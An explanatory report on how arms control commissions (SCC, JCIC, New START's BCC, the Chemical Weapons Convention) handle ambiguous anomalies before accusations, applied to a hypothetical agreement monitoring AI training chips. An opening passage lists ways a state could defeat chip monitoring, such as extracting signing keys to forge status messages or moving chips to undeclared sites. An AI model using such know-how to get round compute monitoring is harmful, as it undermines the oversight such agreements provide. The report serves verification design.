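# How Arms Control Agreements Resolve Ambiguous Anomalies Before Anyone Is Accused, and What an AI Chip Agreement Could Use

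## What an ambiguous anomaly is and what a consultation procedure does

States that limit their weapons by treaty usually also agree on ways to check each other. These checks regularly turn up facts that could mean cheating but could equally mean an accident, a broken instrument or a misunderstanding. Many arms control agreements therefore include a consultation procedure, a series of steps for handling doubts that begins with a private question and can end in a formal finding. The United States and the Soviet Union built one around a joint commission. There are others in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty banning nuclear tests. Researchers have begun to draft similar agreements for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence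 (AI) models, where the same problem would arise.

### A silent chip and a tripped sensor

Suppose two states have agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, and each lets the other monitor its AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for training (AI chips, for short). Every accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure and sends a signed status message at fixed intervals. One night an accelerator in State B stops reporting. The last message to reach State A was a tamper flag, triggered by a sensor in the enclosure wall. The flag means that someone may have interfered with the chip, its enclosure or its monitoring software.

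Hardware of this kind is at the design stage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small auditable processor that monitors the accelerator, and an enclosure that protects both from physical attack.

State A wants the monitoring because State B might gain by cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect some governments to see a strategic benefit in breaking an AI agreement, so they want the others to be able to check compliance instead of relying on goodwill. Satellites and spies can find a new data centre or power line, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that they reveal little about what goes on inside the machines. Monitoring that activity therefore requires the host's cooperation. Chips are the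 natural thing to monitor because they are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, and because a frontier developer needs many of them.

The chip's silence could be the result of wrongdoing. State B's engineers may have opened the enclosure to extract the chip's signing key, which would let them forge status messages later. They may have moved the chip to an undeclared site, or silenced it to see how quickly State A reacts. An employee may also have done any of this without the government's knowledge.

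The innocent explanations are more numerous and much better documented. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators. In two of them a card dropped off its host machine, and in two more a whole machine became unreachable. All four would have looked like silence from outside. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would produce about 14 silences a day. Four events are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the overall failure rate is plausible. The 17 failures scale up to about 61 a day for a fleet of that size, and Lablup cites an outside estimate of one failure every half hour, or 48 a day. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, found that the most failure-prone hardware component was the GPU System Processor, which handles communication with the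 host computer's driver.

Sensors also trip for ordinary reasons. The best evidence comes from hardware security modules, the tamper-protected devices in which companies keep cryptographic keys. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for one product line, lists abnormal heat, abnormal voltage and a failed sensor as tamper events, along with a weak battery on one model. According to Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior*, opening the fan-retaining panel sets off the alarm and cuts communication. Under Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a technician who has cut the mains power has one hour to fit a new fan tray before a tamper event may occur.

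The silence may be a result of the tripped sensor, in which case State A has one piece of evidence rather than two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that responds to tampering by wiping the private key the chip uses to sign its messages, and that could also be designed to destroy the chip. A commercial module already behaves similarly. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, a tamper event resets the device, which then cannot report its status or the cause of the event until someone reboots it. State A therefore cannot learn the cause from a distance, and somebody in State B has to go and look.

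If State A accuses State B at once, it will probably be wrong, and with 14 silences a day it will soon have no credibility left when a real violation occurs. Publicity also makes a small fault harder to admit. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) compared quiet and formal consultations under two other treaties and found that a state can correct a minor problem more easily when only the state asking about it knows. None of the formal cases it examined ended with a clear statement of whether the state had complied. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Chalmers and Wingo acknowledge, because hard cases are the most likely to go public and quiet successes leave no public trace.

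Saying nothing also carries risks. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. Any prohibited work on a chip that left its enclosure in March may be finished by June. State B also learns which alarms State A doesn't follow up. If State B is innocent, silence harms it too, because it can't respond to a suspicion it hasn't heard. UNIDIR counts the chance to demonstrate compliance and allay suspicion among the purposes of verification.

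### Anomalies, and the steps for dealing with them

In this report, an *anomaly* is an observation that does not fit what a party declared or what the others expected, and that has both innocent and guilty explanations. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses more graded terms. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency in a plant's records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. A "safeguards implementation issue" is anything that calls for clarification or follow-up. The agency assesses whether each issue is a possible anomaly, which it defines as an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or an issue that keeps the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. Examples include evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment. Even so, *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an older technical report, treats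 innocent causes as the normal case and uses the resolution process to determine how much an anomaly matters.

A *step* is one level of a consultation procedure, with its own trigger, deadline, audience and decision-maker. Few agreements contain every step below, and many let a worried party skip some, but the steps come in much the same order everywhere.

A consultation procedure starts with a technical query, in which the people who run the monitoring ask the people who run the site what happened. For the silent accelerator, the reply might be a repair log and a photograph of a dead power supply, in which case diplomats would not need to be told.

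If the reply is unsatisfactory, one government privately questions the other. This is a *clarification request* if the agreement obliges the other party to answer. Otherwise it is ordinary diplomacy, which remains available throughout. The UN General Assembly tried to make such questions routine, and so less accusatory, when it endorsed sixteen principles of verification in 1988. Under the fourteenth, which the Italian institute IAI quotes, states should treat requests for information or inspections as a normal part of verification and take care not to abuse them.

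The next part of the procedure is a standing body. Two states, or a small group, may set up a *consultative commission*, where they meet, usually in confidence, to settle questions of implementation and compliance. Larger treaties tend to have a permanent secretariat with technical staff, under a council of member states. The secretariat can supply its own data or pass on a question, which helps a small country with no satellites.

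Outside inspectors then visit the site. The host will have secrets there that are unrelated to the anomaly, so agreements provide for *managed access* rules, which let the host protect those secrets, for example by shrouding equipment, while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the IAEA's version, a state may ask for such arrangements to protect weapons-related knowledge, commercial information or the safety and security of the site, but the arrangements must not stop inspectors from resolving their question. In a data centre, the secrets would include model weights, source code and other customers' work. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make a state less secure.

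A state or treaty body normally considers a *noncompliance finding*, a formal judgement that a party has broken its obligations, only after this. The last step is enforcement, which may mean sanctions, the loss of rights under the treaty or a referral to the UN Security Council. UNIDIR says plainly that verification cannot substitute for enforcement.

The order makes sense because each step is more burdensome and harder to take back than the one before. A government that has announced a violation can hardly withdraw the charge with an apology, as a technician can withdraw a query. The drawback is delay, because a state with something to hide can take all the time each step allows, and evidence may disappear in the meantime. Many agreements therefore let a party go straight to an inspection request if the matter is urgent.

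### Six questions for every case

Two procedures can look alike on paper and work very differently. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. *What triggers the step?* Some procedures open on any doubt at all, others only on a suspected breach of a central rule. The origin of the evidence matters too. Much of it comes from *national technical means*, a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. A government may be unable to show such evidence without revealing how it got it, and Chalmers and Wingo add that other states may not understand or trust what they see.

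2. *Who may start it?* It may be any party, only the party with the doubt, or the secretariat on its own initiative. A wide right to ask also invites questions in bad faith, since a state can bury another in requests and documents to create confusion.

3. *How long may the answer take?* A short deadline preserves evidence, but the reply may then be only that an investigation has begun. For the silent accelerator, someone has to reach the rack, reboot the machine and perhaps send a part to a laboratory, and these jobs run on different clocks.

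4. *Who sees the exchange?* It may stay between two technical teams or go to every party, and sooner or later to the press. Wider circulation puts pressure on an evasive state, at the price of making an honest one more guarded.

5. *Who decides whether the answer is good enough?* Often it is simply the state that asked. A commission that works by consensus gives the state under suspicion a veto, whereas a council that votes can overrule it, though its members may vote with their allies.

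6. *What follows if no answer comes?* Commercial practice is strict here. If the owner of a tripped module finds a harmless cause, Entrust allows a restart where the owner's security policy permits it; if the owner finds no cause at all, the module counts as compromised and has to be destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a milder rule of the same type, under which operators must power off chips whose use the treaty's technical body cannot adequately verify. Rules like these put the burden on the host without calling anyone a cheat. Where an agreement has no such rule, an unanswered question can stay open for years.

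### Three kinds of doubt

What a procedure can achieve also depends on what the parties are in doubt about.

When a fact is in doubt, the parties agree on what the rule forbids and lack only the evidence. For example, they may not know whether someone cut into the enclosure or a sensor failed. Logs, the broken part or a visit can often settle the question, but if the fault also destroyed the record of the event, the cause may never be known. UNIDIR warns that a violator may use the verification process to obtain a clean bill of health, so an explanation that fits one chip should not clear a whole data centre.

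A disputed reading of the text arises when the parties know what happened but disagree about whether the agreement allows it. Suppose State B's technicians opened the fan panel to change a fan, and State B admits it at once. If the agreement forbids "interference with the enclosure", State A can call this a violation and State B can call it maintenance. Inspectors could not settle the dispute, because the facts are already known. The two governments need an agreed interpretation that also covers future fan replacements, and a consultative commission is a good place to write one. Chalmers and Wingo see a similar use for the test-ban treaty's consultation clause, through which states could work out among themselves where noncompliance begins.

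State B may also refuse to cooperate by not answering, sending a reply with no content, or keeping the inspectors at the gate. The IAEA lists denial or restriction of access among its possible anomalies, so under safeguards a refusal can raise a doubt even where none existed before. A refusal is still ambiguous, because the host may be hiding either a violation or lawful military work on nearby machines. Offering managed access, with equipment shrouded and a fixed route through the building, helps to tell these apart, because a host that rejects those protections has fewer legitimate reasons left for refusing. If it does reject them, more analysis of the sensor data is unlikely to help, and the other parties have to decide how long to wait and what to do after that.

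A single case can move from one kind of doubt to another. For example, State A might ask about a sensor. State B replies that the agreement entitles State A to the repair log but not to the network records, and a month later it stops replying. Each stage calls for a different response, because inspectors cannot settle an argument about wording, and a long negotiation about wording helps a state that is stalling while it moves its chips.

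## The US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions, from 1972 to the end of New START

The first US-Soviet consultative commission came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither document provided for inspectors, so each side relied on national technical means, mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or hide weapons from them. Satellite photographs could be ambiguous, so the two governments needed somewhere to ask each other about them.

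### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and the Interim Agreement used the same body. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces the SCC's mandate, along with testimony from Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, a predecessor. The two governments agreed to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The quoted phrase let a government ask about an anomaly without alleging a breach. Either side could also volunteer information, raise unintended interference with its satellites or propose amendments.

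The SCC consisted of two national delegations, each with a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year and had completed 15 sessions by mid-1979. Either government could request an extra session, as the United States did for early 1975. The commission's regulations of May 1973 kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal told the senators that, under the negotiating record, either government could still publish them alone if it thought its interests required doing so.

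A Defense Department paper, returned with the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), describes how Washington decided when to raise a question with the Soviet Union. Intelligence analysts first compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements. If a question seemed to arise, an interagency working group reviewed it, and important or disputed cases went to a panel of senior officials. The president decided whether to raise the matter. Because the intelligence was sensitive, only a few officials in each department saw it.

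Judged by the six questions in the previous section, this arrangement was loose. Either government could start the process over any ambiguity, but there was no deadline for an answer. Only the two governments could judge whether an answer was good enough, and there was no set consequence for failing to answer.

### Shelters and silos

Graybeal thought the Soviet Union's best-founded complaint concerned shelters that the US Air Force put over its Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The Air Force had used small shelters of 300 or 700 square feet since 1962, and in 1973 it began to use prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. These hid the silos completely from above. Four to twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets raised the matter through diplomats in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975, calling the shelters deliberate concealment.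 The Americans replied that the shelters protected curing concrete and welding work from the weather, and that the Interim Agreement exempted existing construction practices.

Both descriptions were accurate. A shelter can keep off snow and also block a satellite's view, so explaining its purpose couldn't remove the Soviet doubt. In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets said that even the smaller ones obstructed their view, and the United States answered that it had done enough. In November 1978, during negotiations for a second treaty, SALT II, the Soviets raised the issue again, complaining that they couldn't tell silos for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters, and the parties wrote a ban on such covers into SALT II. Resolving the matter had taken about six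 years, and the United States never conceded that it had broken a rule.

The American question about Soviet silos was potentially more serious. The Interim Agreement banned new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviets digging silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. President Nixon raised the issue with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June. The Soviets answered that the silos would house launch-control posts, the protected rooms from which crews fire the missiles. Some American analysts had already guessed this but couldn't confirm it.

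Further intelligence received in 1973 and 1974 supported the Soviet account. The United States still raised the matter at the special SCC session of January and February 1975, because it now worried that the Soviets could later convert the new silos to hold missiles. According to the paper that Connor returned, analysts could find no feature of the silos that would prevent this, and there might be about 150 of them if the pattern of building continued. The Soviets repeated that the silos could not launch missiles, and by January 1976 they had not agreed to any visible design change. In early 1977, after further talks and another review of the intelligence, the United States closed the discussion on the basis that the silos were in use as launch-control posts, but reserved the right to reopen it.

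The United States settled the question without sending inspectors. The Soviet explanation gave analysts a specific claim to test, and they tested it through nearly four years of observation. That pace was tolerable because a missile force takes years to build and silos do not move.

The State Department's account of the other questions, printed with the hearing, shows how varied the endings were.

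| Who asked | The doubt | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States, February 1975 | Had the Soviets tested an air-defence radar, the SA-5, in a missile-defence role? | The Soviets denied it. The signals had stopped soon after the question, and Washington closed the matter in April. |
| United States, early 1975 | Was a new Soviet missile, the SS-19, too big to count as "light"? | The parties had never agreed on a definition. They moved the issue to the SALT II talks, which produced one. |
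| Soviet Union, early 1975 | Could the United States reactivate 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers? | Washington described their condition. The discussion lapsed in mid-1975. |
| United States, late 1975 | Was a new ABM radar on Kamchatka outside the permitted test ranges? | The Soviets said that a range had existed there in 1972. The parties recorded it as a test range and clarified the rule for new ones. |
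| United States, 1976 | Had the Soviets missed the deadline for dismantling old missile launchers? | The Soviets admitted it for 41 launchers before Washington could ask. They finished by 1 June and held back the sea trials of replacement submarines until then. |
| United States, 1977 | Was a net over a test silo illegal concealment? | The Soviets said that the rule did not apply, and later removed the net. |

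In the radar and net cases, as with the shelters, one side stopped an activity while insisting that it had been entitled to carry it out. This left the legal question open but ended the activity that had caused the doubt. The missed deadline is the only case in the table where a party admitted a lapse. Its remedy is also the most precise, because the late side gave up using the replacement weapons until it had caught up.

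### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could also help direct a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

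The United States raised the radar repeatedly in the SCC and received the same answer each time. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, gives the critics' account of what followed in *"New START" and Missile Defense* (2010). He writes that Soviet diplomats denied everything and insisted that the matter belonged in the SCC alone, so that any attempt to take it elsewhere looked like an attack on arms control. By 1988 the United States was warning that it might declare a material breach, which under treaty law could entitle it to suspend or end the treaty, but it never declared one.

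Doubts about the radar were resolved outside the commission. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen walk through the unfinished building, and the following month it halted construction. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty. Ford suspects that this had less to do with the treaty than with the collapse of Soviet power.

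Time had helped with the launch-control silos, because continued observation supported the Soviet explanation. At Krasnoyarsk, further observation could not help much, because the radar's position and direction were already clear and the Soviets would not change their account of its purpose. The SCC could not send anyone to the site or rule on the explanation.

The six cases in the table, along with the silos and shelters, show that Ford goes too far in calling the SCC "singularly ineffective" at resolving compliance disputes. A second explanation for its failure over Krasnoyarsk is that neither government was putting much effort into the commission by the time this case, the hardest, reached it. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the first Reagan administration played down the SCC's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating further limited useful discussion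 there. Even so, a more active commission would have had no way to overcome a flat denial.

### Routine problems under START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) brought inspectors onto missile bases, and their inspections gave rise to many more small anomalies. The treaty's commission, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), consisted of the United States and four successors to the Soviet Union (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine).

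U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) includes the American statement at the close of the twelfth session, on 12 December 1995. Russian inspectors had noticed a Poseidon submarine missile in a museum at the Washington Navy Yard that was not on the treaty's list of display items. It was an inert mock-up that had stood there since 1980, and the United States promised to add it at the next data update. The inspectors had also asked about a device at a submarine training centre in Georgia, which the United States said could not hold or launch a missile. American inspectors had objected to flying to Russian sites in An-12 cargo planes not equipped for passengers, and they accepted Russian assurances that this would stop.

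The two delegations also made the next inspection easier. The American Minuteman II and Minuteman III missiles have identical first stages, so an inspector counting stages in a storage hall couldn't tell them apart. The United States put permanent decals reading "II" or "III" on the motor casings. Inspectors and their escorts would agree on the spot how best to measure the height of buildings that housed rail-mobile launchers.

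Some problems took much longer to resolve. Inspectors had the right to count a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, but the host could cover them to protect their design. Russian inspectors had doubts about what was under the covers on the Minuteman III. By June 1997 the United States had let them look through view ports in the transport vehicle, lifted part of a safety screen and, at one team's request, loosened the cords so that the soft covers draped over the objects beneath. This form of managed access let the inspectors see each object's approximate shape and that the cover wasn't hanging over empty space. The United States still maintained that its original practice had been legal.

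The JCIC could also handle an admitted departure from the rules. By 2000 Russia had run short of money to finish shelters for 18 mobile launchers of its SS-25 missile, nine at each of two bases, and was keeping the launchers in maintenance buildings instead. The United States agreed to inspect them there, provided that inspections also covered the unfinished sites where the launchers were supposed to be. Otherwise Russia could have hidden extra missiles at the uninspected location. In its statement, the United States described the arrangement as temporary, set a review after about two years, denied that it was a precedent and said that cooperation would end if Russia extended the practice elsewhere.

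In July 2010 Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said in an interview that no disagreement under START I had become an alleged violation, as reported in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* (2010). She said the parties had resolved the most significant disputes, which were over movements of Russia's SS-27 mobile launchers and American inspections of re-entry vehicles on certain Russian missiles. The State Department acknowledged at the same time that several long-standing issues were still open when START I expired in December 2009. Gottemoeller called these issues minor and technical, and said both sides had agreed to keep them confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check her judgement. She also had reason to present the record favourably, because she was trying to persuade sceptical senators to approve New START.

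### New START's commission

That new treaty, New START, entered into force in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of official documents, includes the treaty's text. Under Article VIII, a party that expected its own actions to create an ambiguous situation had to take measures to prevent a misreading, for example by giving information in advance, without waiting for the other side to ask.

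Under New START, compliance questions went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). According to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the commission could resolve these questions, decide how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. It could also change technical provisions of the treaty's protocol, but changes to substantive rights or obligations were outside its power and needed ratification. The commissions of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Open Skies Treaty can also make technical changes to their treaties. The BCC had to meet at least twice a year unless both parties agreed otherwise.

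The limit on the commission's powers reflected a political worry. Ford noted in 2010 that the commission could amend the protocol section defining its own role, and that American conservatives feared it might restrict missile defence without the Senate's consent. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic* (2010) describes an earlier case involving missile defence agreements that the SCC produced in 1997. In 2000 Russia's parliament refused to let another treaty, START II, take effect until the United States ratified those agreements, and START II never entered into force.

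Much of the work of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) began with inspectors, who recorded ambiguities in the official report of each visit so that both governments had the same description of the problem when they discussed it. Agreed statements attached to the treaty settled some awkward cases in advance, and the commission added numbered agreements as new cases appeared. The first was *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012), and six more followed by April 2017.

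Agreement Number 5, from February 2014, dealt with covers again, this time on the Trident II submarine missile. The United States had demonstrated at a Georgia submarine base in 2005 how it fitted them. The agreement gave inspectors a way to check by measurement whether a cover they saw later was fitted the same way, so the two sides would not have to argue over whether it looked right. The American hosts took two measurements from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third stage, in front of the inspectors. The inspectors averaged the readings, and the result had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. The figures went into the inspection report.

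Agreement Number 4, from September 2012, is the closest precedent here for a tamper flag. Inspectors left their radiation detectors in sealed containers on the host's territory and needed to know when they returned whether anyone had opened the containers. The agreement allowed them to apply tamper-detection seals, but only of makes that both countries could buy, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse the equipment. If a seal showed tampering, the team leader had to give the host's escort the supporting data before leaving the country and attach a copy to the report. The host would therefore see the same evidence as the inspectors while the events were still recent. The question then went to the BCC or to another channel that both sides accepted. The agreement does not treat a broken seal as proof of a violation.

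The commission also decided each year how many launches would be covered by the exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty provided for this exchange on equal terms but did not fix the number of launches. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set it at one per side, and the parties chose the same number in every later year up to 2019. The exchange was modest, but it required the two delegations to meet and reach an agreement each year, including the years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

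### The converted launchers and bombers

The most persistent technical dispute under New START concerned the conversion of American weapons. The treaty let a party meet its limits either by destroying launchers and bombers or by converting them so they could no longer perform their nuclear role. The US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

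In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the US conversions had made the tubes and bombers incapable of nuclear use. It also complained that the United States had relabelled four training silos so that they fell outside the count. The disputed tubes, bombers and silos numbered 101, and by Russia's count they raised the US total from the declared 800 launchers and bombers to 901. The United States maintained that its conversions met the treaty's requirements.

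The treaty offered ways to address this kind of doubt. A party had to exhibit the first converted item of each type and demonstrate the results. Inspectors could later visit to confirm other conversions, and the BCC could discuss whatever remained unclear. But a visit was of limited use here, because Russia's main concern was whether American technicians could reverse the work. An inspector can see that a part is missing without learning how long it would take to put back. A promise not to reverse the conversion would not have resolved that concern, since Russia would have had to take it on trust.

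American officials had the same worry in 1975, about Soviet launch-control silos that might be turned into missile silos. They looked for a physical feature that would rule this out but found none, and eventually accepted evidence of how the silos were being used. Russia did not accept that kind of evidence for the converted American tubes and bombers. The US Senate had also required a yearly report on whether any Russian conversion procedure was ambiguous. The commission discussed the American conversions over several years without announcing a solution, and Russia still counted them among its grievances when it suspended the treaty.

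The parties might have avoided much of this by agreeing at the start on how hard a conversion must be to undo. They had a benchmark for the position of a missile cover, accurate to three centimetres, but no standard for conversions that both accepted.

### How the commission stopped meeting

In March 2020 the two governments paused inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors from June 2022, and it tried to send its own team that August. On 8 August Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection, under a protocol clause for exceptional cases.

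The statement reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives Russia's reasons for the exemption. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, and transit countries had tightened their visa rules. Russian inspectors therefore could not reach the United States on equal terms, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles on the way to Russia. Russia also cited the number of COVID-19 cases in the United States. It said the exemption would end once the two sides had solved these problems.

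Commissions had handled problems like flights and visas before, as with the cargo planes of 1995. The BCC was due to meet in Cairo at the end of November 2022, but Russia called off the session shortly before it began. Russian officials said Washington wanted to discuss only the return of inspections and ignored Russia's concerns, and they cited American support for Ukraine. On 31 January 2023 the State Department found Russia noncompliant for refusing inspections and for failing to hold a commission session within the treaty's time limit. NATO repeated both charges three days later.

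President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation. His reasons went well beyond travel. He said the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and gain access to its nuclear sites, and that any return to the treaty would have to take account of the British and French arsenals. The United States replied that the suspension had no legal force. In March it proposed an emergency session of the BCC, and Russia refused.

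The United States then withheld its own half-yearly data and, from 1 June, most notifications about its weapons. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing telemetry. It called these steps reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Both countries said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, and both still gave notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

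The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the State Department's account of 2024, shows the effect of losing these channels. American officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But Russia's last declaration had been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Under the treaty, inspectors could have checked the warheads on up to ten missiles a year, though the report acknowledges that this would not have removed all the uncertainty. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it was observing the limits but declined to discuss the American concern. The department therefore recorded a "serious compliance concern" about the warhead limit, which is weaker than a finding of violation, and had no forum for pursuing the matter.

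New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty could not legally be extended again and that its limits no longer suited a world in which China was expanding its arsenal quickly. Russia's envoy in Geneva said the treaty was not extended because Washington wanted to keep its nuclear capability, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the United States had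 not taken up Putin's offer and there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The only agreement since then is a general one to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it set no timetable. In early December 2026, Washington and Moscow had no treaty limiting their nuclear forces and no commission where either could raise doubts about them.

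### The secrecy objection

Critics have long argued that confidential commissions bury violations. In the 1970s Melvin Laird, a former US defence secretary, accused Moscow of cheating on SALT I in an article for *Reader's Digest*. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press column of the period, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance responded by sending the Senate an 18-page report that found no clear-cut violations. The report drew largely on the SCC's secret proceedings, so a reader who distrusted the government could not check it. Ford adds that there is always some support for one more attempt at a quiet solution, so a private forum can give a violator years of cover.

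Buchheim defended the privacy of the exchanges, arguing that it had made them unusually candid and that six congressional committees received accounts of what happened. Graybeal thought publicity would have led outsiders to treat every ambiguity as a violation and a sign that the agreements were falling apart. When the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed SALT II, it expected the Soviets to exploit any ambiguity as far as they could, but it still judged the SCC a valuable forum for resolving compliance issues.

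The evidence supports the critics' complaint about delay more than their complaint about concealment. The State Department published a case-by-case account of the SALT I disputes in July 1979, and the senators released most of their secret hearing six weeks after holding it. Krasnoyarsk was public knowledge for most of its history. Reagan openly accused the Soviets in 1984, but they did not admit the violation for more than five years. The SCC lacked a deadline and someone who could reject a bad answer, and opening its meetings to the press would not have provided either.

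The handling of the disputes left over from START I is harder to defend. The public has only officials' assurance that they were minor, and those officials had agreed with Russia to keep the details confidential. New START partly addressed this problem by making the BCC's written agreements public unless the commission decided otherwise, though its discussions stayed private. As a result, anyone can now read the commission's rules on seals and missile covers.

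## Clarification requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets time limits for most answers to clarification requests, unlike the rules of the US-Soviet commission. The convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, and it has 193 members. They run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague. A Director-General heads its staff, the Technical Secretariat. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the work, and all members meet each year as the Conference of the States Parties.

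### The steps of Article IX

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the consultation procedure in paragraphs 1 to 7. Paragraph 1 requires member states to consult on any matter concerning the convention's purpose or implementation, either directly or through the OPCW or the United Nations. It sets no deadline.

Under paragraph 2, states should, "whenever possible", first try to settle doubts between themselves. This covers doubts about compliance and related matters "which may be considered ambiguous", almost the same phrase that the United States and the Soviet Union used for their commission. A state that receives a clarification request must supply "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how the information resolves the matter. The two governments may also arrange their own inspection, and they need not tell anyone else about the exchange.

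A state can instead make its request through the Executive Council, which must then inform every member of it. The table sets out the time limits for both routes.

| Paragraph | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One state questions another directly, and the other answers | 10 days from the request |
| 4(a) | The Council passes a state's question to the other government through the Director-General | 24 hours from receipt |
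| 4(b) | That government answers the Council | 10 days from receipt |
| 4(c) | The Council forwards the answer to the state that asked | 24 hours from receipt |
| 4(d) | The state that asked finds the answer inadequate and has the Council ask again | None |
| 4(e) | The Council may have the Director-General set up an expert group, which reports on the facts | None |
| 4(f) | The state that asked, still unsatisfied, requests a special session of the Council | None |
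| 7 | The state requests a special session of the Conference | Available after 60 days, or at once if the matter is urgent |

A first answer through the Council should therefore take at most 12 days. The 60 days in paragraph 7 run from the original request to the Council, which leaves about 48 days for a second answer, an expert report and a special session of the Council. These steps have no deadlines of their own, so a slow second answer can use up all of that time.

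The expert group examines "all available information and data", but paragraph 4 gives it no right to enter a site. Under another article, a special session of the Conference needs the support of one third of the members, or 65 states. The Council and the Conference may recommend measures at their special sessions. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a state under suspicion has no veto.

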